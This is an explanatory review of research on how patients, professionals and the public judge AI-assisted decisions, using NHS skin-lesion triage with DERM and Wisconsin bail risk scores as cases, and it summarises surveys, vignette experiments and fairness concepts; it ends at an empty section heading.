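# How People Judge AI-Assisted Decisions in Medicine, Justice and Other Fields, and What Qualitative Studies Should Measure

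## What an AI-assisted decision is and who judges it

An AI-assisted decision is a decision about a person in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system supplies a prediction or recommendation and a human has the final say. Doctors, judges, recruiters, lenders and benefits offices make some decisions this way. According to *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), safety, ethical and legal concerns often make full automation undesirable in fields such as health care and criminal justice, while purely manual work can be slow and inaccurate. The people whom the decisions concern, the professionals involved and the wider public judge whether a decision was fair, whether the system deserves trust, and whether anyone had the right to decide that way. Researchers study these views with opinion surveys, experiments, interviews, observation of working systems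 and citizens' juries.

### A skin lesion and a bail hearing

In England, a family doctor who suspects skin cancer sends the patient to an urgent hospital pathway. Only about 6% of these referrals are skin cancer, and dermatologists are scarce. Some hospitals have therefore adopted DERM, a system from Skin Analytics. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a special lens, and DERM classifies the picture. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* describes what happens next. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case and decides what to do. If the label is benign, the hospital can either have a clinician look at the case as well, which the health service calls a "second read", or let the patient leave the urgent pathway based on the label alone, with advice to keep watching the lesion.

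In May 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and devices, conditionally recommended DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, second readers at two hospital trusts overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM had proposed. By one estimate, the second read raises the share of cancers caught from 95% to about 98%, but it keeps more healthy people in the queue.

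In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first court appearance decides whether to release an arrested person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors, including age, criminal history and past court attendance, to score three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime, and committing a new violent crime. It is a fixed, published points system, so it counts as AI only in the broad sense that researchers in this field use. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose which combinations of scores lead to which recommended conditions of release, so the same scores can produce different advice in different places.

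*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County. In each of 1,891 cases, the trial randomly determined whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 25% when the judge had. When they differed, the recommendation was usually harsher.

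### Advice, hybrid procedures and full automation

AI advice is the system's output alone, such as a label for a lesion or a recommendation of cash bail. Experimenters call it a hybrid procedure when a human consults that output and then decides. In a fully automated decision, the system issues the result without human judgement on the individual case.

An opinion about a score is different from an opinion about a judge who has read it, though people often treat the two as the same when they talk about "the algorithm". The Dane County results show why the distinction matters. The recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but following it mechanically would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide, at least for predicting missed court dates and violent crime.

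One device can also produce both kinds of decision. NHS England recommends that hospitals consider starting with second reads and move to autonomous use once they have confidence in the set-up, but that patients with black or brown skin keep the second read for the full three years. Once a hospital has moved to autonomous use, one patient with a benign label can therefore be discharged automatically while a clinician decides about another patient with the same label.

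A score can also count as an automated decision when a human makes the final choice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use in deciding on loans, but grants no loans itself. *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports the ruling that such a score is itself an automated decision in so far as banks give it a "determining role". Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, lists the three conditions that EU law sets: a decision about an individual, solely automated processing, and legal or similarly significant effects. The first condition was in doubt because it was unclear whether a number that one firm passes to another is a decision.

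The test from European law is also useful in Wisconsin, although that law does not apply there. The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 75% of cases after seeing it and in 70% without seeing it. The score's influence is the difference of about five percentage points, so a high agreement rate alone is weak evidence of who is deciding.

### Who does the judging

*Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), an interview study with practitioners and decision subjects, separates the people around such a system by role. Decision subjects are the people the decision is about. Users are the professionals who receive the recommendation and decide. Builders design, develop and deploy the system. To these roles we must add onlookers, who have no part in the case: voters, journalists, and most people who answer a survey or take part in an online experiment.

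Patients experience the DERM decision mostly as a wait and a result. Evaluators interviewed 21 people whom hospitals had offered the assessment. These interviewees were highly satisfied, particularly with the speed, though for some the professional's check was important to accepting the AI. In 18 interviews, clinicians welcomed the help with waiting times, but some worried that DERM would label harmless lesions as high-risk and lead to needless biopsies. Skin Analytics, which builds DERM, focuses on what the device is authorised to do. Its *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes a device that may make clinical decisions on skin cancer "without oversight". The company maintains that this covers discharging benign lesions on every skin type, including those for which NICE wants a dermatologist's review. The lay members of NICE's committee, the closest to onlookers in this case, preferred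 a face-to-face examination. They feared that patients cleared by the AI alone would not trust the result and would return to their family doctor. This is a prediction about other people's trust, so it is weaker evidence than a patient's own account.

People involved in a bail decision see different parts of it. The judge reads the score alongside the facts of the case and may also hear both sides' arguments and input from victims. The PSA's builders look at prediction across roughly 750,000 past cases, while the defendant sees one hearing. APPR, which helps courts adopt the tool, advises them in *About the Public Safety Assessment* to give the scores to the person charged. The Dane County analysis, however, assumes that the arrested person did not know whether the judge had the scores. A defendant who does not know this can judge the hearing and its result but cannot have an informed view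 of the AI's part in either.

Onlookers sometimes see patterns across cases that nobody in the courtroom, including the defendant, can see. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) recounts how the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, another risk score that some American courts use. COMPAS made as many mistakes about white defendants as about black defendants, but the mistakes about black defendants more often went against them.

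### Trust, reliance, legitimacy and fairness

Trust is an attitude in which one expects another party to serve one's goals when one is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the AI's recommendation, whether or not one trusts it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on explainable AI, bases this distinction on Lee and See's definition of trust and argues that questionnaires are suited to measuring trust and observation to measuring reliance.

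People's opinion of a system can easily differ from whether they follow it. A patient whom DERM has cleared may doubt the result but stay at home because another appointment would take months. A hospital that counted return visits would record this patient as satisfied. Professionals can be in the same position. One practitioner whom Vereschak and colleagues interviewed said that users may follow a system because they "have no other solutions". Conversely, a judge who thinks well of the PSA may set its advice aside because of something in the case that the nine factors leave out.

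Reliance on AI is appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, so more reliance is not always better. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Trust ratings do not measure either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance. Twenty of them recruited novices, so much of what researchers know about reliance does not come from people who make such decisions for a living.

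Legitimacy is the belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed. A defendant may expect nothing good from a judge and still accept that the judge has the right to set bail. A patient could trust DERM to spot a melanoma and still object that no hospital should discharge people without a doctor's involvement.

Researchers borrowed a three-part division of fairness from the study of how organisations treat people. Distributive fairness concerns the outcome. Procedural fairness concerns how the decision was made, whatever its outcome. Interactional fairness concerns whether the person received respect and adequate reasons. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) applies the same division to AI, while *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) treats the giving of reasons as an additional kind, informational fairness.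 The 2018 paper also describes the kinds as distinct but correlated, since a thorough explanation helps people judge whether the procedure was fair.

Suppose a judge glances at a low score and grants a signature bond before the defence lawyer has spoken. The defendant has won but may still feel unheard. That feeling matters to courts. *Beyond Procedural Justice* (2012) summarises the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that fair procedure mattered more than a favourable outcome in people's encounters with law enforcement. Interactional fairness can also differ from the fairness of the outcome. A dermatologist might explain a mistaken discharge patiently and in full, so that the patient is treated well as a person but still gets a bad result.

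Studies do not use these terms consistently. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, found that research concentrates on outcomes and lacks a coherent, multidimensional concept of fairness. Some computer scientists reduce procedural fairness to which inputs a system uses. By that definition the PSA does well because it uses neither race nor gender, but the definition leaves out whether the defendant was heard.

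### Why driving came first, and what a crash leaves out

Much of the early evidence on how people judge machines in moral situations came from studies of driverless cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) used an online game, launched in June 2016, in which a driverless car cannot avoid a fatal accident. Players saw two outcomes and clicked on the one they preferred. The scenarios varied nine factors, such as whether the potential victims were young or old, many or few, passengers or pedestrians. The game collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

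Bonnefon and colleagues, who also worked on the Moral Machine, say psychologists favoured such problems for a practical reason. A dilemma about who gets a scarce resource, in this case safety, suits an experiment, whereas values like dignity and privacy are hard to quantify. The game also went viral, and only a crowd as large as the one it drew could cover some 26 million possible dilemmas.

Awad and colleagues acknowledged several limits. Their players chose to take part, and they answered before any driverless car had faced such a choice on a road. Every scenario fixed the victims' identities and fates with certainty, and none involved a player's spouse or child. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that most of the evidence on blame also comes from driving. People blame a driverless car more than a human driver for a comparable crash, but they blame the human more when human and machine both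 fail. It is unclear whether either pattern holds outside driving. Unlike with comparable crashes, people react more strongly to discrimination by a human than by a machine.

The larger problem with the crash as a model is that it measures views about distribution, because people have to say which outcome a machine should choose. Some medical problems do involve distribution, such as matching kidney donors with recipients by algorithm, but those in the skin clinic and the bail court mostly do not. People worry that DERM will be wrong, and about who will be there if it is, but it does not have to choose whom to save.

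Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. A pedestrian in a self-driving car crash has none. The car acts "in a fraction of a second", as Awad and colleagues put it, and the pedestrian has never met whoever set its priorities. A patient, by contrast, has a family doctor who made the referral, receives information about DERM, and must consent before the system analyses an image. The patient has time to ask for reasons and a professional who can give them, and can seek further advice after discharge if the lesion changes. For defendants, the *Pretrial Risk Assessment Primer* (2019) states that a risk score should never lead to detention without a due process hearing, at which the state carries a higher burden of proof.

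### Being fair and being seen as fair

Whether a decision is fair and whether people see it as fair are separate questions with separate evidence. Computer scientists answer the first with formal criteria. Take bail, and write D = 1 for cash bail, G for a person's group, and Y = 1 if the person would commit a new crime on release without a deposit. Demographic parity requires equal rates of cash bail across groups:

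P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

Equalized odds requires the same equality separately among those who would offend and those who would not:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds is hard to check in a real court because nobody learns what a person required to post cash bail would have done on a signature bond. The criteria can also conflict, so that no system could meet them all, and a system called "fair" in this formal sense is fair by a standard that somebody chose.

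In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) observe that a system can meet such a standard and still strike people as unjust. They hypothesize that people judge a system against their own picture of how it works, which is often incomplete. They argue that a fair system must pass both a formal audit and the assessment of the people it affects. The proposal is conceptual and has no results yet. One objection to the second requirement is that perceptions can rest on mistakes. Patients complain that medical AI is opaque, for example, while overestimating how well they understand human doctors. A high fairness rating therefore cannot show that a system is fair, but a low one is still worth investigating because people may be objecting to something that error rates don't measure, such as a judge who did not listen.

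DERM's second read for patients with black or brown skin raises both questions. NICE's committee asked for professional review of these cases until better accuracy data exist, because in two of the studies it considered, 0% and 1% of participants had black skin. More accuracy data would not show whether these patients see the extra check as protection or as a slight.

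## What opinion surveys find about AI in medicine, courts and public services

Surveying a large number of people is the most direct way to learn how they see a safeguard such as the second read. The percentages estimate the whole population's views if researchers sample it at random, but a survey of whoever is willing describes only the people who answered, however many there are.

### Americans on AI at the doctor's office

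The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, and published two reports on their views of AI in health care. In the October report, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), 60% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks like diagnosis and treatment in their own care, while 30% were comfortable. 47% expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, and 10% expected AI to improve it. For patients' health, 37% expected better outcomes, 36% expected worse outcomes, and 26% expected little difference. At least 11% of respondents therefore expected a worse relationship without expecting worse health. The difference between these two expectations resembles the one between interactional and distributive fairness.

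Pew also asked whether AI should do each of eight tasks on its own, do it with a human making the final review, or have no part in it. For translating for a patient, 26% accepted AI on its own, 52% wanted human review and 12% wanted no AI. For decisions on health insurance claims, only 5% accepted AI on its own, and 46% wanted no AI. Calling Americans "open to AI" groups people who accept full automation with those who accept AI only with human review. Even for translation, two thirds of the people open to AI wanted human review.

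In the August report, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026), 72% of respondents said it was extremely or very important that providers tell them about using AI in their care. About half (53%) felt they had little or no say over whether a provider does so, and 63% wanted more say, while 21% were comfortable with the amount they had. These findings matter for contestability because patients who don't know that AI was used in their care cannot challenge its use.

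Both reports draw on the same week-long survey, so they don't corroborate each other. Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly selected addresses. According to Pasquini's *Methodology* (2026), 86% of the panel members invited to this survey took part, but the response rate is 3% when it includes people who declined to join the panel or later left it. The margin of error of ±1.8 percentage points covers only chance variation from random sampling, not any difference in outlook between people who join polling panels and people who don't. Weighting can reduce that difference but cannot rule it out.

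### Patients in hospital

Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, collected questionnaires from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. Hospital staff handed out the forms and displayed them in places such as waiting rooms, about half of them in radiology departments.

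When asked how much they trusted an AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis, 43.6% of patients answered "much" or "very much", 37.7% chose "medium", and fewer than a fifth chose "little" or "very little". The survey used a convenience sample, and differences between hospitals accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in patients' answers, so the worldwide percentages depend partly on which hospitals joined the study.

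Surveys often miss the vulnerable patients served by safety-net health systems in the United States. For *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, Phelps, Vossler and colleagues (2026) surveyed 313 patients of one such system, in San Francisco, from November 2024 to January 2025. About 92% wanted to be told when clinicians use AI tools in their care, and 82% wanted clinicians to oversee the tools. About 64% would trust AI recommendations given to their doctor, for example to detect sepsis early or adjust diabetes medication. Only 43% had heard of AI that diagnoses disease.

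The response rate was 5%. Even after weighting, 40% of the sample was white, compared with 22% of the hospital's patients, and 30% was Hispanic, compared with 42%. The survey was also electronic, which favours people who are comfortable with computers. The survey's results are therefore weak estimates of what safety-net patients in general think. The survey is more useful for its concrete scenarios, some of which describe tools that the health system already uses.

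### From "second opinion" to "decides"

The same patients can look welcoming or wary depending on what a question has the AI do. Busch and colleagues put all of the following to their respondents:

| What the question describes | Favourable answers |
|---|---|
| Certified AI software is available to doctors as a second opinion | 67.9% |
| Certified AI software analyses X-ray images | 59.3% |
| Certified AI software diagnoses cancer | 54.6% |
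| A highly accurate AI makes a vital decision for the patient | 42.9% |
| AI makes the diagnosis alone (one of five arrangements to choose from) | 4.4% |

The first three questions share an answer scale, so the drop of 13 points between a second opinion and a cancer diagnosis probably comes from the change in the AI's role. For the last question, patients instead had to suppose that AI and doctors were about equally accurate and pick the arrangement they preferred. Almost three quarters (72.9%) chose a joint diagnosis in which doctors make the final decision, and only 6.6% wanted doctors to work without AI. The 54.6% and the 4.4% don't contradict each other, because the cancer question leaves open whether a doctor is involved, and many patients who answered it favourably may have assumed that one was.

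Smaller changes in wording can matter too. Yam and colleagues describe 60% of Americans as uncomfortable with AI "being used" for tasks like diagnosis. Fingerlakes1.com's *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), a local news story, describes the same 60% as uncomfortable if their provider "relied on AI". Many readers take "used" to mean that the doctor consults AI, which is a hybrid procedure, and "relied on" to mean that the doctor does what AI recommends, which is close to full automation even though the doctor signs off.

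The 64% of safety-net patients who would trust recommendations "given to their doctors" seem to fit this pattern, since that wording leaves the doctor in charge. But they were different people answering a different survey, so the wording may not explain their answers. A pollster would have to assign wordings to respondents at random to isolate the effect of a phrase.

Answer options can also produce differences that look like differences of opinion. Pew's 72% for the importance of disclosure is well below the safety-net survey's 92%, but it counts only people who answered "extremely" or "very" important. Adding the 16% who chose "somewhat important" brings the total to 88%. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which lists the questions and answers, shows that half the sample also got a simpler yes-or-no question about whether a provider should tell them about AI.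 The share answering yes ranged from 56% for scheduling an appointment to 81% for making a diagnosis.

Busch and colleagues were puzzled to find that only 57.6% of their patients viewed AI in medicine positively, yet 71.4% preferred health facilities that use it. They suggest that patients may see AI as the mark of a modern hospital. The answer options may also explain the gap. The general question had a neutral option, which 32.6% chose, but the question about facilities had none, so patients without a view had to lean one way or skip it.

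### Courts and public services

The newest opinion study on law covers two uses of AI that differ from the one in Dane County, where a judge reads a score and then decides. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 488 people in Germany in June 2025, using a commercial panel with quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents read a story about a tenant and a landlord who each consult generative AI about their rights. When they can't agree, they go to court, where another AI tool mediates without a human judge. Respondents then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the benefits of each use outweigh the risks. The average was 3.29 for consultation and 3.28 for mediation, both slightly above the midpoint.

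The near-tie is surprising because EU law classes AI mediation as high-risk and AI consultation as a lesser risk. But it is weak evidence that Germans don't mind losing the judge, because every respondent rated both uses after reading one story, about a tenancy dispute in which nobody's liberty was at stake. Kieslich and colleagues also cite an earlier German survey of 71 uses of AI, in which people saw deciding legal cases as high in risk and low in benefit. In the tenancy survey, AI errors were the most common worry about both uses, but the lack of a human element ranked third for consultation and second for mediation.

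In 2018, the Pew Research Center asked American adults about a case closer to bail, a computer program that scores the risk posed by people up for parole. It was unacceptable to 56% and acceptable to 42%. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because by June 2026, 51% of American adults used AI chatbots, a kind of product that hardly any of them could have known in 2018.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 publications from 2011 to 2025, nearly 60% of which relied on surveys. It reports that people tend to support AI that seems to add to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and to be sceptical of AI that seems to replace judgement or threaten rights, as in security and surveillance. But this comparison does not separate the field from the AI's role in it. If questions about medicine usually describe an assistant and questions about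 policing describe a replacement, AI in medicine will get more support even from people who have no preference between the fields.

Pew's list of eight tasks partly avoids the problem because all eight are in health care. Acceptance still varied greatly and was lowest for insurance claims. Deciding a claim is more like deciding a welfare benefit than reading a scan, because an organisation applies its rules to determine whether a person receives money. The insurance result is a reason to expect resistance to AI in benefits offices, though it may partly reflect what Americans think of insurers. There is less direct evidence on public services. Only 21 of the 251 publications that Biały and colleagues reviewed concern public administration.

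Researchers also disagree about whether trust in an institution carries over to its AI. Biały and colleagues report studies in which it does. Kieslich and colleagues found that people who considered the German legal system fair were no more likely than others to think that the benefits of legal AI outweigh its risks. Believing that AI recommendations are fair, unbiased and trustworthy did predict acceptance. But their analysis held that belief constant, so it would hide the connection if confidence in the courts makes people think better of AI in general and therefore accept legal AI.

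### Differences between groups and over time

Surveys are good at showing how groups differ. In the hospital survey, women were somewhat less trusting of AI than men. Their odds of giving a more trusting answer about diagnosis were about three quarters of men's. Answers differed more by knowledge of AI. The share of patients with much or very much confidence that AI can improve health care was 45.0% among women and 51.4% among men, compared with 35.9% among those who had never heard of AI and 77.3% among self-described experts.

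Phelps and colleagues found a similar link between awareness of AI and seeing more benefit than risk in it, and they suggest that educating patients could build trust. The link alone does not support that suggestion, because a survey that questions everybody once cannot show whether the awareness or the favorable view came first. People who already like AI may read more about it, and the hospital questionnaire's example of an expert was someone "involved in AI development".

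Health may matter more than sex or knowledge for judging what decision subjects think. Among patients in very good health, 50.4% would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them, compared with 26.0% of those in very poor health. Busch and colleagues suggest that people grow more cautious as AI becomes more likely to affect their own care, but they also offer other explanations, including depression and bad experiences with earlier treatment. The sickest group had only about 200 people, but the gap is still a reason not to use a mostly healthy sample to predict how seriously ill patients will react.

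In the Pew survey, 55% of upper-income adults expected AI to improve patients' health, compared with 25% of lower-income adults. Asian Americans were the most open to AI in insurance decisions, at 65% compared with 40% of white adults. They were also the least likely to consider disclosure highly important, at 62% compared with 75% of white adults, according to Becker's *Patients want a say over AI in their care*, a medical trade press article.

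Opinion on how AI would affect health outcomes has hardly changed overall since Pew asked about it in 2022, but the youngest and oldest adults moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share expecting worse outcomes rose from 29% to 45%. Among those aged 65 and over, the share expecting better outcomes rose by eight points to 42%.

The share of Americans comfortable with their health care provider relying on AI fell between two Pew surveys, but the drop may not reflect a change in opinion. Pew surveyed 11,004 adults for the earlier report, *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI*, and IT-Online, a technology news site, reported that 39% would be comfortable. In 2026, 30% were comfortable and 60% were still uncomfortable. The share who gave neither answer rose from about 1% to about 10%. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer to many questions in 2026.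 If it did so here, some people without a firm view may have chosen that answer instead of saying they were comfortable.

HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports a steeper decline in a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre, with the share of Americans open to AI in their care falling from 52% in 2024 to 42%. Opinion could have risen between 2022 and 2024 and then fallen back, which would fit both this poll and Pew's stable figures on outcomes. Alternatively, being open to AI and expecting it to improve health may be different attitudes.

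### Reasons and experience

Survey percentages rarely show why opinions change. Ravi Tripathi, the Ohio State centre's chief informatics officer, attributes the decline to the hype cycle that any new technology goes through. It could equally come from bad experiences with chatbots, or from worries about jobs that have little to do with medicine.

Some researchers also ask people to write down their reasons. The safety-net patients wrote 939 comments about what would make them trust particular tools, most often mentioning a doctor's oversight and rigorous evidence that the tool works. Phelps and colleagues had a language model assign each comment to a single theme, so a comment that mentioned both counted towards only one.

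Kieslich and colleagues sorted the risks and benefits that people named into categories and counted them. They planned to do the same with respondents' explanations of how they weighed the two, but after reading 100 answers to each question, they judged the explanations too varied to count and analysed them as text instead. Some respondents wanted no machine involved in a dispute between people, while others would accept one with lawyers "sitting in the background". Two people can both choose 3 on the scale, one because they are indifferent and the other because their strong hopes and fears balance out.

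Researchers also can't ask follow-up questions about a written comment. If a patient writes that they want "oversight", it may be unclear whether they mean a doctor who examines every case or one who is available if something goes wrong, which are two different services in the DERM pathway.

Most survey respondents are also judging something they aren't aware of having experienced. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 16% said a provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% were not sure. Of that 16%, only 22% felt they understood extremely or very well how the provider had used it. Most respondents are therefore predicting how they would feel, and an actual diagnosis or refused claim might change their answers.

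## Experiments with patients and the public on AI-assisted medical decisions

Unlike most surveys, a vignette experiment randomly assigns people to read different versions of a short written case, called a vignette, and then asks them to rate the decision it describes. Participants are still imagining their care, but because the versions differ only in the details under study, researchers can attribute a difference in ratings to the difference in wording.

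### One skin lesion, two versions

Lee and Rich (2021), in *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, ran an experiment on skin cancer screening. Participants read some facts about the disease and imagined sending photographs of their skin to a provider, which was a physician in one version and an AI in the other. The versions were otherwise the same. In both, the provider had learned to recognise cancer from a large set of images and would give results in a week. Participants rated the fairness of the decision and their trust in it from 1 to 7. At the end they had to recall who had made the decision, a manipulation check to identify people who had missed that detail.

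The result is a difference between two averages. For fairness, it is the human–AI fairness gap:

gap = mean fairness rating of the human's decision − mean fairness rating of the AI's decision

Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the groups should be similar in age, health and liking for technology, and these factors are unlikely to explain a large gap. However, the matched wording describes an unusual doctor, who learned from a dataset and never meets the patient, so the vignette may leave out much of what people value in a real doctor. It also cannot reproduce the fear of waiting for a result. Both problems limit its ecological validity, meaning how closely a study's conditions resemble the real situation.

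Researchers can vary the circumstances of a decision as well as who makes it. Pezzo and Beckstead (2021) asked 172 people to imagine that they had a suspicious mole and could either wait in a crowded waiting room to see a doctor or use an AI device instead. They varied the wait from 30 minutes to more than two hours and the device's accuracy from 85% to 95%, and kept the doctor's accuracy at 90%. Each person judged several combinations, which is good for studying trade-offs but makes it easy for participants to guess what the study is testing. Other researchers therefore assign each person to only one condition.

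The AI in Lee and Rich's vignette decides alone. A study of AI assistance with the same lesion would need one version in which a dermatologist reads the AI's label before deciding, and another in which a dermatologist decides without it.

### Uniqueness neglect

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) proposed that people resist medical AI because they believe an algorithm cannot take account of what is particular about them. Their explanation, which they called uniqueness neglect, has been influential. In their experiments, resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised or was for somebody else. According to *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care*, Longoni and Bonezzi found that 40% of people signed up for a diagnosis from a human provider and 26% for one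 from an AI.

These results hold when all else is equal, which is often not the case. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) clarified in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that people weigh their resistance against other considerations. In an American experiment, *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, 52.9% of respondents overall chose a human doctor and 47.1% chose an AI clinic. Reading that the AI was more accurate than specialists raised the odds of choosing it by 48%. Reading that the clinic's staff would listen carefully to the patient's preferences and values raised them by 27%. The second effect fits uniqueness neglect, but because the staff would be doing the listening, it could also come from a wish for human contact.

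If people resist medical AI because they worry that it will overlook their particulars, the theory predicts that this resistance will vanish when a doctor reads the AI's output and then decides, since the doctor can take those particulars into account. Longoni and colleagues found this in their ninth experiment. But the prediction depends on people believing that the doctor makes the decision.

### What the AI contributes, and when the doctor sees it

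*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) challenges that belief. In the first of its two experiments, 489 people in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor, for a diabetes screening, a detached retina, a risk prediction and a glaucoma check-up. The doctor always made the final decision. One group read about a doctor who didn't use AI. In the "descriptive" condition, AI highlighted features in images of the retina. In the "diagnostic" condition, it also suggested a diagnosis.

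On a seven-point scale, trust in the decisions averaged 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with descriptive AI and 5.00 with diagnostic AI. Participants in the diagnostic condition were also more inclined to think that the provider would neglect their unique circumstances (3.24, compared with 2.96 without AI). The doctor's presence had not removed uniqueness neglect, contrary to what the 2019 theory predicts. However, the difference in perceived neglect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers put back the people who had failed the manipulation check.

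The second experiment, with 570 people, added timing. In the "concurrent" versions, the doctor looked at the scans and the AI's output together. In the "sequential" versions, the doctor made an assessment first and only then consulted the AI. The average ratings were:

| What the doctor used | Trust in the decisions | Uniqueness neglect | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 2.93 | 5.54 |
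| Descriptive AI, concurrent | 5.51 | 2.79 | 5.89 |
| Descriptive AI, sequential | 5.54 | 2.89 | 5.84 |
| Diagnostic AI, concurrent | 4.87 | 3.46 | 5.38 |
| Diagnostic AI, sequential | 5.35 | 3.07 | 5.67 |

When the doctor saw everything at once, participants trusted doctors 0.64 points less with diagnostic AI than with descriptive AI. When the doctor judged first, the difference was 0.19 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Participants also trusted doctors with descriptive AI more than doctors without AI, a difference that had not been significant in the first experiment.

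People minded the sequential version much less than the concurrent one, even though the AI had no more information about the patient. In comments that may explain the difference, many said they feared that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor, and one wanted doctors to state their own view first and "not be primed by the AI's suggestion". Perceived uniqueness neglect may therefore come partly from thinking that the doctor has deferred to the machine.

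The order of events may not fully explain the difference. In the sequential versions, the doctor also told the patient the first assessment before turning to the AI, so participants could have been responding to the doctor's openness. About 70% of participants were women, and most were employees studying part-time. Their average age was about 25, whereas glaucoma and diabetic eye disease are more common in older people.

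Willingness to follow the advice varied less than trust, possibly because every visit ended with a worrying finding that needed action. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* summarises five studies in which people were less willing to follow an AI's recommendation when the news was good. This is relevant to DERM, whose benign label is good news and can send a patient home. DERM also labels the lesion before a dermatologist looks, which resembles the arrangement that Schaffernak and colleagues' participants trusted least. Yet the patients whom evaluators interviewed about DERM were highly satisfied, so how people rank imagined procedures does not reliably predict how satisfied they will be with a real one that saves them a long wait.

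### AI compared with a risk calculator

Doctors used risk calculators long before they had machine learning. A doctor enters facts such as age and smoking, and a simple formula estimates the patient's risk. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) compared these calculators with AI. In the summer of 2024, each of 1,185 American adults read six scenarios, ranging from a lung biopsy to a vaccination. The doctor made the recommendation alone in two scenarios, with a risk calculator in two and with AI in two.

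The odds that people trusted rather than distrusted a recommendation were 35% higher for a doctor alone, and 41% lower for a doctor with AI, than for a doctor with a calculator. Intentions to follow the recommendation differed less. The odds of being likely rather than unlikely to follow it were 16% lower with AI than with a calculator, and did not differ significantly between a doctor alone and a doctor with a calculator. When asked which arrangement they preferred, people most often chose the doctor with a calculator for five of the six medical conditions, with 46% to 54% of choices. For depression, the doctor alone was narrowly ahead. The doctor with AI got about a fifth of the choices for every condition.

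People trusted a doctor working alone the most but preferred a doctor who used a calculator. A researcher who asked only about trust would have reported a different favourite from one who asked only about preference.

The definitions that participants read probably influenced the results. Rossi and colleagues told them that calculators' predictions are easy to explain because calculators use simple maths, but that AI "cannot always explain the rules it used". The low ratings for AI may therefore reflect a dislike of unexplained predictions as much as a dislike of AI. The PSA, a points system used in bail decisions, is more like these calculators than like a neural network, so calling it AI in a survey could reduce support for it.

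A lack of explanation cannot fully account for the double standard, since the scenarios did not explain how the lone doctor reasoned either. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge's *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* shows that people tend to overestimate how well they understand human doctors. This tendency may account for the double standard.

Participants' written concerns provide little support for uniqueness neglect. Only 25 of 1,172 responses about AI were mainly about personalisation, compared with 37 of 1,176 responses about calculators. The researchers gave each response a single code, which lowers both counts, but if the worry were specific to AI, it should have come up more often in the responses about AI.

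### Does telling patients about AI harm the doctor?

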